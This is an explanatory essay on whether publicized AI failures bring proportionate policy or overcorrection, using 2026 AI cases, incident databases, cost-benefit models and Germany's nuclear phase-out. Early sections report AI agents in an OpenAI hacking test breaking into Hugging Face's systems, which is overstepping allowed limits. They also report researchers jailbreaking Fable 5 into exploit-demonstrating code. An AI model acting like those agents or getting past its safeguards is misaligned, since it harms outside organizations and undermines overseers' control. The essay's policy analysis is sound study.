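# Do Publicized AI Failures Lead to Proportionate Policy or to Overcorrection?

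## What is a publicized AI failure, and who responds to it?

A publicized AI failure is an event that reaches the news and in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone, nearly does so, or turns out to be capable of it. Governments, companies and customers may respond with laws, bans, product withdrawals or new internal rules, or do nothing. Two cases from the summer of 2026 drew very different responses. On June 12 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the controls stayed in force for 18 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 700 AI agents (models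 that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and code. Several bills and a round of voluntary commitments followed, as did a Senate hearing described in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

In the June case, Anthropic knew of no harmful result, yet the government acted at once and with legal force. In the July case, the agents compromised a real company's infrastructure, and Washington responded over the next ten weeks mostly with questions, proposals and promises. Governments may react too strongly to less serious failures and too weakly to more serious ones, but two events can't establish that pattern. Whether they did so here depends on how much danger the Amazon finding pointed to, what a quick measure against OpenAI could have achieved, and what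 officials knew on June 12. What they knew is hard to reconstruct because their letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### What sets off a response

The clearest trigger for a response is harm caused by an AI system in use. Between 2024 and 2026, several prominent news stories described people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in AI chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Near misses also count. As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), whose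 own working definition includes both events that did harm and events that could have.

A demonstration is a test or staged experiment showing that an AI system can do something dangerous, though the harm has not happened. For example, the Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, into writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit one of them.

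Sometimes a company's announcement of a new capability is enough to prompt a government response. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Strictly speaking, a more capable model is not a failure, but officials who restrict a model for what it might do are making the same kind of judgment as officials who react to a demonstration, with less evidence.

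The Hugging Face breach shows that a test can become an incident, as this one did when the agents reached another company's machines.

Sorting these triggers matters because they provide different evidence. Analysts can in principle count the harms from a system in use and compare them with exposure, the amount of use over which the harms occurred. A demonstration proves that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens, and on its own it reveals little about how many people could repeat it or would want to. When a capability is announced, outsiders often have to start from the account of the developer, which has a product to sell.

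### Who responds

Legislatures respond to AI failures by writing bills, and the same failure can prompt proposals for different remedies. Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office. A second bipartisan bill, from six other House members or an overlapping group, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to another report from Lieu's office.

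Regulators and executives can act faster because they already hold powers. The June export controls, for example, needed no new statute. Regulators and executives can also bargain with companies. In late September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

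Platforms and customers respond through what they sell, buy and demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. After the June episode, they began drafting a common scale with Anthropic for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon was also the source of the demonstration.

AI companies change their own products and practices. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, TechSpot reported. Anthropic trained a new filter against the Amazon technique and accepted that it would flag harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was responding to a government order, which was itself a response to a demonstration, so much of the burden created by a publicized failure can come from steps taken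 well after the first official act.

Courts also respond, but only when someone sues. In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued, asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission.

Who responds to an AI failure, and whether anyone does, seems to depend on more than the harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reviewed 962 recorded AI incidents and found only 48 with a tagged response. They did not find that an identifiable culprit made a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses, while incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes, seemed to prompt the greatest demand for legislation. They also found tentative signs that organizations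 harmed by AI got more substantial answers than individual users did. An incident without a tag may still have led to a law or an investigation, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and the definition centered on public statements by the developer or operator.

### What incident databases contain

The 962 cases come from the AI Incident Database, which much of the research on this subject uses. An incident database is a public catalog of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can learn from one airline's mistake. AI has no comparable investigators. The EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither required anyone to make those reports public as of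 May 2026. Volunteers and non-profits have therefore built their catalogs from what others had already published.

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when a member of the public, or quite often an editor, fills in a web form with the web address, author, date and full text of a document, usually a news article. An editor then checks the document against the tests in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). It must describe a specific event in which someone suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only when something outside the system prevented the harm, so a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

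If the event already has a record, the editor adds the new article to it as another report. Otherwise, the editor writes a new record with a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Nobody at the database investigates what happened. The entries are publicly documented allegations, and editors mark them as such with words like "reportedly".

Incident counts mostly exclude demonstrations. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced a separate category of "issues", risks that have not yet turned into events, after a backlog of submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident. Under the current guide, a vulnerability report without real exploitation is generally an issue. The Hugging Face breach would then be an incident. The Amazon finding ordinarily would not be, even though it took a product away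 from users worldwide, so anyone who counts incidents to explain policy will miss it. In practice, the database does include some demonstrations. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, three of the twelve matches were reports of safety tests.

A harm enters the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account, and somebody submits that account. The account can be a court filing or a regulator's notice, and Atherton and McGregor prefer these to journalism as the founding document of a record, but most of the material is news and trade press. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, examined three incident databases and found that all of them took their cases from media coverage.

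This is why the entries record publicity as well as harm. News coverage favors acute and dramatic events, especially those that English-language outlets pick up. A chatbot that slowly makes a child dependent on it rarely produces an event that a reporter could date. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) raises this problem about its own collection of 1,331 incidents involving children. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that large companies from English-speaking countries appear more often than their share of the harm warrants. Coverage also differs with an outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning US outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects.

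Attention also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AI Incident Database receives more reports when AI is in the news and fewer per failure once such failures become routine. The database held a little over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 962 by March 2025. The totals alone don't show whether those 200 or so additions reflect more dangerous systems, more people using them, or more journalists looking for stories.

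This is less of a defect for a study of publicity, though. Later articles about an event are added to the same record as extra reports, so the number of reports roughly measures how much attention the event drew. Richards and colleagues found between one and 58 reports per incident.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Complaints about overreaction to AI failures tend to mix up three separate matters:

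1. Does publicity cause policy?
2. Does the policy fit the risk?
3. Does the expectation of a bad policy change what people disclose?

The order of events proves little about causation. The September accord came after the Hugging Face breach, but it also came after the June export controls and a long run of chatbot lawsuits. The Kill Switch bill is more closely tied to the breach, since Lieu himself pointed to it. But lawmakers were already worried about the hacking abilities of new models, according to a further report from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, so the breach may have brought forward a bill that was coming anyway. Causes are also hard to separate in historical comparisons. Lupo's review of earlier technologies lists loss of life and the intensity of media coverage among the factors that determine whether an accident leads to regulation, but deaths also attract coverage.

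A policy response is proportionate when the risk it removes justifies the burden it imposes, given what was known at the time. Overcorrection imposes a greater burden than the risk reduction is worth, while underreaction passes up a measure whose benefits would have outweighed its burden. Neither judgment depends on what prompted the policy, so a law passed entirely because of headlines can still be good, and a measure that officials developed calmly and out of public view can be poor.

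A government can make both errors in response to one event if it severely restricts a single product and leaves the general cause alone. The June controls may be an example. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones and some from competitors, could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report, though it had an obvious interest in that result. If Anthropic is right and the capability was harmless, the government overcorrected. If Anthropic is right but the capability was dangerous, the government did too much by taking two models away from their users and too little by leaving tools on sale that were equally useful to an attacker. The comparison with other models can't settle whether the capability was dangerous, because that depends on what an attacker could have done with it.

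A researcher who expects a narrow finding to shut down a product worldwide has a reason not to disclose it, or to tell only the developer. A company that expects an honest account of an accident to lead to a clumsy law also has a reason to withhold it. Liu reported that at the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents go unreported, which would leave lawmakers guessing how common they are. If fear of overreaction contributes to this underreporting, it also leaves less evidence for judging whether the fear is justified.

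## How can anyone tell whether a response was proportionate?

Much of the academic vocabulary for this question comes from the political scientist Moshe Maor. Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) uses "policy overreaction" to mean much the same as overcorrection, a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. Maor's earlier work defines underreaction as a slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Politicians may overreact deliberately, to please the public or to look well informed, so Maor's LSE blog post, *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines*, distinguishes deliberate disproportionate responses from mistaken ones.

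Maor's definition allows the costs and benefits to be "objective and/or perceived". If perceived benefits count, a measure that calms a frightened public has a benefit even when it prevents no accidents, and it becomes hard to call any popular measure an overreaction. Maor accepts this and calls overreaction "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation".

A related objection is that "proportionate" depends on whose losses count. The June export controls took a tool away from Anthropic's customers worldwide, while any protection went to the owners of vulnerable software. A US official who counts only American losses, a programmer in another country and a hospital that fears hackers could each do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. No formula can settle how much weight each of them deserves, but an analyst can check whether the weights change the conclusion.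 If a measure causes more losses than it prevents even when the analyst ignores the company's lost sales, the conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight those sales get.

### The sum

The test compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes:

**risk removed = (incident rate without the measure − incident rate with it) × exposure × harm per incident**

A hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars has one serious accident per 10 million miles and will drive 20 million miles next year. Each accident does $5 million of harm. A proposed rule would cost $7 million and halve the accident rate, reducing the expected number of accidents next year from two to one. It would therefore prevent $5 million of expected harm at a cost of $7 million, which makes it a mild overcorrection on these numbers.

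Two of the inputs are harder to estimate than they look. Nobody observes the rate that would have occurred without the measure, so analysts usually substitute the rate from before it took effect, which overstates the measure's effect if the rate was already falling. Analysts also have to count the harm from what people do instead, including any accidents passengers have if the rule sends them back to driving themselves.

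A response should be judged by the estimates that decision-makers could reasonably have made at the time. Christoph Meyer warns in *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy* that hindsight often distorts such judgments. A government that prepares for a flood that never comes hasn't necessarily overreacted, because the risk may have justified the preparation. It is still fair to blame officials for not knowing what they could easily have found out.

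### How much should one accident change the estimate?

Whether "it was only one accident" is a good argument depends on how much experience came before the accident. The standard way to work this out is the Gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part assumes that accidents happen independently at a steady but unknown rate per mile. The Gamma part describes the analyst's beliefs about that rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like a past record of *a* accidents in *b* miles and give a best estimate of *a*/*b*. If *k* more accidents then happen in *t* more miles, the new best estimate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*).

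Two hypothetical fleets have the same estimated accident rate but records of very different lengths, and each has one accident in its next million miles. Both expect to drive 20 million miles next year, and both face the $7 million rule.

| | New fleet | Established fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Record so far | 1 accident in 10 million miles | 100 accidents in 1 billion miles |
| Estimated accidents per 10 million miles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
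| Record after one more accident | 2 in 11 million | 101 in 1,001 million |
| New estimate per 10 million miles | 1.82 | 1.01 |
| Change in the estimate | +82% | +0.9% |
| Harm the rule would now avert | $9.1 million | $5.0 million |

The same accident justifies the rule for the new fleet, but the rule is still too expensive for the established one, so a regulator who treated both fleets alike would be wrong about one of them.

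The new fleet's updated estimate is still very rough. Its true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 5 accidents per 10 million miles, while the established fleet's is almost certainly between 0.8 and 1.2. A stretch without accidents also changes the estimate much less than an accident does. If the new fleet had driven that extra million miles without an accident, its estimate would have fallen by only 9%. For a new system, it is therefore roughly proportionate to react strongly to one early crash and barely at all to a quiet month, even though this can look hysterical.

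The model's weak point is its assumption that the accident rate stays steady. A software update can change every car overnight, and AI companies replace their models every few months, so a long record with an old model may be little evidence about its successor. An investigation can also reveal far more than the number of accidents does. If a crash came from a flaw that every car shares, one accident may justify a recall, even for the established fleet. The model also can't be applied to a staged demonstration without further assumptions, because there is no mileage from which to calculate a rate.

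### Stopping first and finding out afterwards

Suppose a reported product fault has a one in ten chance of being real, and investigators need a month to check. If the fault is real, leaving the product in use for that month will do $100 million of harm. Halting it costs $5 million whether or not the fault is real. The halt averts an expected $10 million of harm for $5 million, so the regulator should order it. Nine times out of ten the alarm will prove false, and critics will be able to say the $5 million was wasted. But ten such halts would cost $50 million and avert about $100 million of harm.

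A permanent ban would avert the same harm during that month, but it would then keep costing $5 million a month in the nine cases out of ten where there was nothing to fix. The advantage of the halt is that the regulator can undo it cheaply once it knows the facts.

A halt is easiest to defend when officials can readily lift it and nobody could repair the harm it might prevent. An investigation can't bring back someone who has died, and a developer can't recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once strangers have copied them.

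The possibility of catastrophe changes the calculation more drastically and makes it less reliable. If the harm at stake is $100 billion, a chance of one in 10,000 justifies the same $5 million halt. At one in a million, the halt averts an expected loss of only $100,000, far less than it costs. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by counting past cases, because there are none, so the verdict depends on a guess. A government may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. It helps to calculate instead how likely the disaster would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost.

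### Why news counts can't supply the rate

The formula requires a rate, but for most AI harms the only public record is a collection of news stories. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the self-driving entries in one such collection, the AI Incident Database, with a better source, California's mandatory company filings. The state requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, with penalties for failing to do so, so the filings don't depend on press coverage. The researchers count the period they studied as 85 months, although the dates they print, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions.

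The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship. A straight-line relationship with one series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

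They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the news entries and once using California's filings. The two sortings agreed in 15.3% of months. Random sortings that used each label as often as the real ones did would have agreed in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most possible, which here is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the news entries were almost useless for identifying the phase shown by the filings.

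The gap exists partly because the two sources count different things. The database covers incidents outside California and includes human-supervised Teslas, while the state's filings include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and those months could never match because California had at least one collision every month. News may follow the most serious crashes better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests. But judging whether the cars are becoming more dangerous requires incidents per mile, and the news entries don't include mileage.

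Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly incident count was flat, but the number of incidents per million autonomous miles trended downward. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, kept the count from falling. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate weren't changing.

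Comparing trends partly gets around the problem of missing reports. If newspapers report one incident in ten both before and after a new law, the comparison between the two periods is still accurate, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers. But a notorious failure is likely to change how hard reporters look. Recorded incidents may then rise as the law takes effect, making a good law appear to have failed. Growing use has a similar effect. Mengesha and colleagues class a harm as "mitigating" when more people are exposed to it but harm per use is not rising. In that situation, the total number of victims can grow while the safeguards are working. They recommend giving no verdict when the plausible estimates span more than a hundredfold or experts can't agree on a range.

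### A finished measurement: Germany's nuclear phase-out

Outside AI, economists have done the full calculation for a policy that followed a famous accident. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the streets. Angela Merkel's government, which had recently extended the lives of the country's newest reactors into the 2030s, suspended the extensions almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022.

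*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2020 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, examines the ten reactors that had closed by 2017. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity production, demand, weather and fuel prices to predict each power plant's hourly output. They ran it once with the closures and once as though the reactors had stayed open, and the difference is the estimated effect of the policy. Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, 38% of what it would otherwise have had. Hard coal replaced more than half of that, and imports and gas supplied most of the rest.

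By their estimate, burning the extra fuel killed about 1,100 people a year through air pollution. They valued these deaths at $8.7 billion a year, or $7.9 million each, using the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, higher operating costs $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, so the net cost was about $12 billion a year.

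Jarvis and colleagues changed several assumptions to test their result. Valuing a life at $3 million cut the net cost to $6.4 billion. Multiplying the cost of nuclear accidents and waste by ten raised the benefit of closing the reactors only to $2 billion. A separate method using readings from pollution monitors near the plants put the damage from deaths at $4.3 billion, half the main estimate. The journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), extends the data to 2019 and gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This range is preferable to the working paper's estimate of $12 billion, which is considerably higher.

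They also asked how likely a disaster would have had to be for the closures to be worth their cost. At $12 billion a year over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion, and the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost was about $750 billion. The chance of a Fukushima in Germany during those years would have had to be one in three. Lower published costs for the phase-out reduce that to between one in ten and one in four. For comparison, the working paper cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who examined the record of nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) and estimated a 50% chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if its reactors were as risky as the average, the chance over 21 years was about 1% at most.

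Critics mostly dispute the comparison with a Germany that kept its reactors. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call the claim that the phase-out meant more coal misleading. Electricity from coal fell from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 241 in 2018. They trace the boom in wind, solar and biomass to the original phase-out law of 2002. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) calls the argument that Germany should have closed its coal plants first "revisionist history".

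Falling coal use doesn't refute the study, because coal use could have fallen further if the reactors had kept running. The argument about renewables is better. If the same politics led to both the reactor closures and the wind farms, a model that removes the closures but keeps the wind farms compares Germany with a country that could never have existed. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this argument by assuming that the 2011 decision led to an extra 30 terawatt-hours a year of renewable electricity, which reduced the net cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. This addresses the effect of the 2011 decision reasonably well, but not the longer history that Ramana and Delumeau have in mind.

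The number of deaths is less certain than the direction of the result. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from WePlanet, a campaign group that favors nuclear power, gives a total of 24,000, but 1,100 deaths a year for 15 years would be 16,500. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) notes that the working paper counted only deaths inside Germany, though pollution crosses borders. It accepts that the assumptions are open to criticism but finds the gap between costs and benefits too wide for different assumptions to close.

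Given what the government knew in 2011, taking eight old reactors offline for testing was defensible. If the estimates are right, the mistake was making the halt permanent two months later without weighing the costs and benefits. Nobody then had eight years of hourly data, and some of the research on pollution and mortality came later. But coal smoke was already known to kill, and according to Toulouse School of Economics, the government made no cost-benefit assessment before it decided.

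Most Germans disagreed, with 81% supporting the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that they may have lacked information about its costs and benefits, and that people can easily picture a reactor accident but struggle to link a death from air pollution to any one power plant. Those supporters may share a fear of such accidents, though, and relief from that fear is a perceived benefit by Maor's definition. The economists gave this relief no value, and it would have to be worth billions of euros a year to overturn their result.

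### Four checks

No AI incident has had a study like this. Four questions are usually within reach, even when the answers are incomplete:

1. Did the incident rate, measured against exposure, fall after the measure took effect?
2. What did the measure cost, and who paid?
3. Was a narrower measure available that would have removed most of the same risk?
4. Did anyone later reverse the measure, and for what reason?

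The most useful question is often whether a narrower measure would have worked, because it avoids the hardest disputes, such as how much a life is worth. If a cheaper step would have prevented the same accidents, the extra spending achieved nothing. Officials must have been able to take that step with the powers and knowledge they had at the time.

Reversal is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is also the easiest to misread. Officials may lift a measure because it was a mistake, but also because the investigation has finished, the company has fixed the fault, or the people it burdened lobbied effectively. Washington lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. It could have been correcting a panicked decision, or it could have stopped a product until the developer added a new filter and then allowed it back on sale. A measure's survival doesn't show that it was proportionate,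 either. Germany never reversed its nuclear phase-out, and its last three reactors closed in April 2023.

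## Why do some failures change policy while others do not?

After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, while France, which relied much more heavily on nuclear power, kept nearly all of its plants running. Both governments were reacting to the same accident, so its severity can't explain the difference. Three theories try to explain why some shocks produce laws and others don't. They are compatible, but they make different predictions about the size and content of the response.

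### Focusing events

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Thomas Birkland (2019) reconsiders research on focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that move an issue onto the political agenda. By Birkland's definition, an event is a potential focusing event if it is rare, is harmful, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Officials and an industry can often handle a problem quietly if they learn of it first, but they lose that advantage when the public learns of it at the same time.

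News organizations cover such an event because it offers dramatic pictures and sympathetic victims. Most of the coverage is negative, which weakens the small circle of insiders who had controlled the issue. Groups that want change then present the event as a policy failure that their proposal would have prevented. Groups that prefer the existing rules try to slow the debate until people start asking what the change would cost.

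In early work, Birkland used the deaths and property damage an event caused, and the number of people it might affect, to explain how much attention it received. By these measures, large, concentrated harms should get the most attention. Deaths in one plane crash draw more attention than the same number spread across many car accidents, even though flying is safer.

Birkland had also assumed that the causes of an event become clear afterward, which narrows the debate to a few sensible remedies, but he now doubts this. The September 11 hijackers had carried weapons through airport security and entered cockpits whose doors didn't lock. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but it also quickly passed the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year later and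 reported in 2004. After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were easy to legislate.

The size of a disaster may predict how much attention it gets, but the resulting law depends heavily on what people already wanted and what the institution can do. As a result, even a large response can miss the cause of the accident.

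### Policy windows

This view of where laws come from owes much to the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to believe need action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from organized interests.

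A policy window is a short period in which the three come together. A focusing event can open one, as can a shift in a routine statistic such as the crime rate. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in a proposal, then try to attach it to the problem currently getting attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that some of them work in public, as lobbyists do, while others are analysts or academics whom few voters have heard of.

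Most windows for policy change close before a law passes. An event also tends to lose its effect unless firmer evidence of a problem accompanies it, according to the account of Kingdon's theory in *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a case study of tuberculosis infection control in South Africa.

Germany in 2011 fits this pattern well. The Fukushima accident had made the danger of nuclear power vivid, a 2002 law already provided a model for a phase-out, and the government faced mass protests and, about two weeks after the accident, an important state election. France had no comparable plan and would have lost far more by giving up nuclear power.

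On Kingdon's account, a minor event can produce a major law if a proposal is ready and the politics are favorable, while a terrible event can produce nothing. Whether the response is proportionate depends largely on how good the existing proposals are, because policymakers in a hurry take a measure designed for another purpose instead of designing one to fit the event.

Multiple streams theory is easy to apply after the fact, which should make readers suspicious of it. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that the theory's flexible concepts make it popular but also weaken it, and that most scholars apply it superficially. An analyst can always say that the streams had met if a law passes, or that one was missing if it fails. Birkland concedes a similar problem with focusing events, because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its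 effects appear. A proper test would list the proposals available before the accident and then check whether the new law came from that list.

### Availability cascades

Neither theory explains much about why people come to believe that a risk is large. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A frightening story makes examples easier to recall. People who know little about the subject see that others are worried and reasonably take this as evidence that the risk is large, so the worry spreads.

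Social pressure strengthens public concern about a failure. Once concern looks like the normal view, anyone who doubts it risks seeming callous or corrupt, so doubters keep quiet or pretend to agree. Their silence removes counterevidence from the public debate, which makes the danger look better established than it is and makes dissent riskier for the next doubter. The process stops when nobody gains by changing what they say in public. By then a law may be in place, and it can survive the discovery that the original evidence was wrong, because each doubter who speaks up alone still damages their own reputation and changes little.

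Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but did not consider them threatening. Alarming newspaper stories continued, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, organized protests that kept the neighborhood in the news, including one that brought coffins to the state capitol. New York's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense.

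In 1980 someone leaked a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and it reached the front page of the *New York Times* before the agency's reviewers had checked it. Scientists later discredited the study. The governor's panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusion had little influence. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress created the Superfund program to clean up abandoned waste sites nationwide. The program began with $1.6 billion for five years, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

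Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody had shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. That may be too dismissive, since state health researchers who followed former residents for longer later reported some signs of more premature births and birth defects than elsewhere. But officials didn't know this when they spent the money, and a real hazard at one site wouldn't show that waste dumps deserved to rank first among environmental problems, as they did in a 1987 survey of Americans.

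This theory predicts the weakest link between harm and response. The same facts can lead to panic or indifference depending on what the first reports emphasize, so a nation's rules should end up inconsistent. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that US rules on steering columns and space heaters cost $100,000 per life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost more than $10 million. Cascades can also draw attention to a danger that governments had neglected, or hide a danger from view. For example, if people treat women who report rape as liars, fewer will report it, and the risk will look smaller than it is.

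An important objection is that fear does not always come from misjudging probability. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticize Sunstein's wider proposal to leave risk regulation to expert cost-benefit analysis. They argue that regulating risk also endorses some cultural values over others. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children may know that serious harm is rare and still object to a machine acting as a child's confidant. More accurate statistics would not resolve that concern, so it would be wrong to assume a cascade whenever the public is more worried than the experts.

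### How well do the theories fit AI incidents?

In the review by Richards and colleagues, the closest thing to a test on AI cases, incidents with a known culprit were no more likely to have a response. Editors had tagged 163 of the database's 4,743 reports as responses, and those reports covered 48 of its 962 incidents. The last column in this table combines two sets of shares from the review to show roughly how often each kind of incident had a tagged response.

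| Who was behind the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known organization built and operated it | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Builder and operator both unknown | 9.4% | 29% | 15% |
| All incidents | 100% | 100% | 5% |

About 80% of the incidents with unknown makers involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Responses came mostly from victims, campaigners and legislators, because there was no company to respond.

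The most prominent case began in October 2023, when a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had circulated among their classmates. One victim said more than 30 girls were affected. A parent wrote to other parents, who organized meetings and pressed the school to act. The police investigated but recovered no images. One student and her mother lobbied in Washington. The state committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images.

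Deaths and damage, which Birkland used to measure events, poorly explain why some failures change policy. The three incidents with the most tagged responses were the Westfield images, *Sports Illustrated*'s alleged use of invented AI authors, and the racially diverse Nazis generated by Google's Gemini. None killed anyone, while some of the 41 Tesla crashes in the database were fatal. Symbolism, which Birkland also considered, explains more, since the crashes that led reporters to blame Tesla rather than the driver often involved a car hitting a parked emergency vehicle.

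Kingdon's account fits Westfield best. The victims were schoolchildren, a bill already existed, and anonymous perpetrators have no lobbyists. His account also helps explain why, as Richards and colleagues found, legislators concentrated almost entirely on punishing the perpetrators, even though many were impossible to identify because social media platforms had let them post anonymously. Legislators had an easy precedent for punishing people who share intimate images, whereas regulating platforms would have meant a fight with large companies.

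The evidence for all this is thin. The difference between 4% and 15% comes from about 16 incidents in one group and 14 in the other. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official, unprompted statements from a responsible company, which is what the editors had originally set out to collect. Because the database relies on English-language news, it can't show how often AI harms in general lead to action. The number of reports on an incident is also a weak measure of attention, because a single volunteer often submits many of them and stops when new articles become repetitive or they run out of time.

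### Harms that nobody can date

Two government scandals show how long a serious harm can continue when it never becomes a sudden event. Both involved software much simpler than today's AI.

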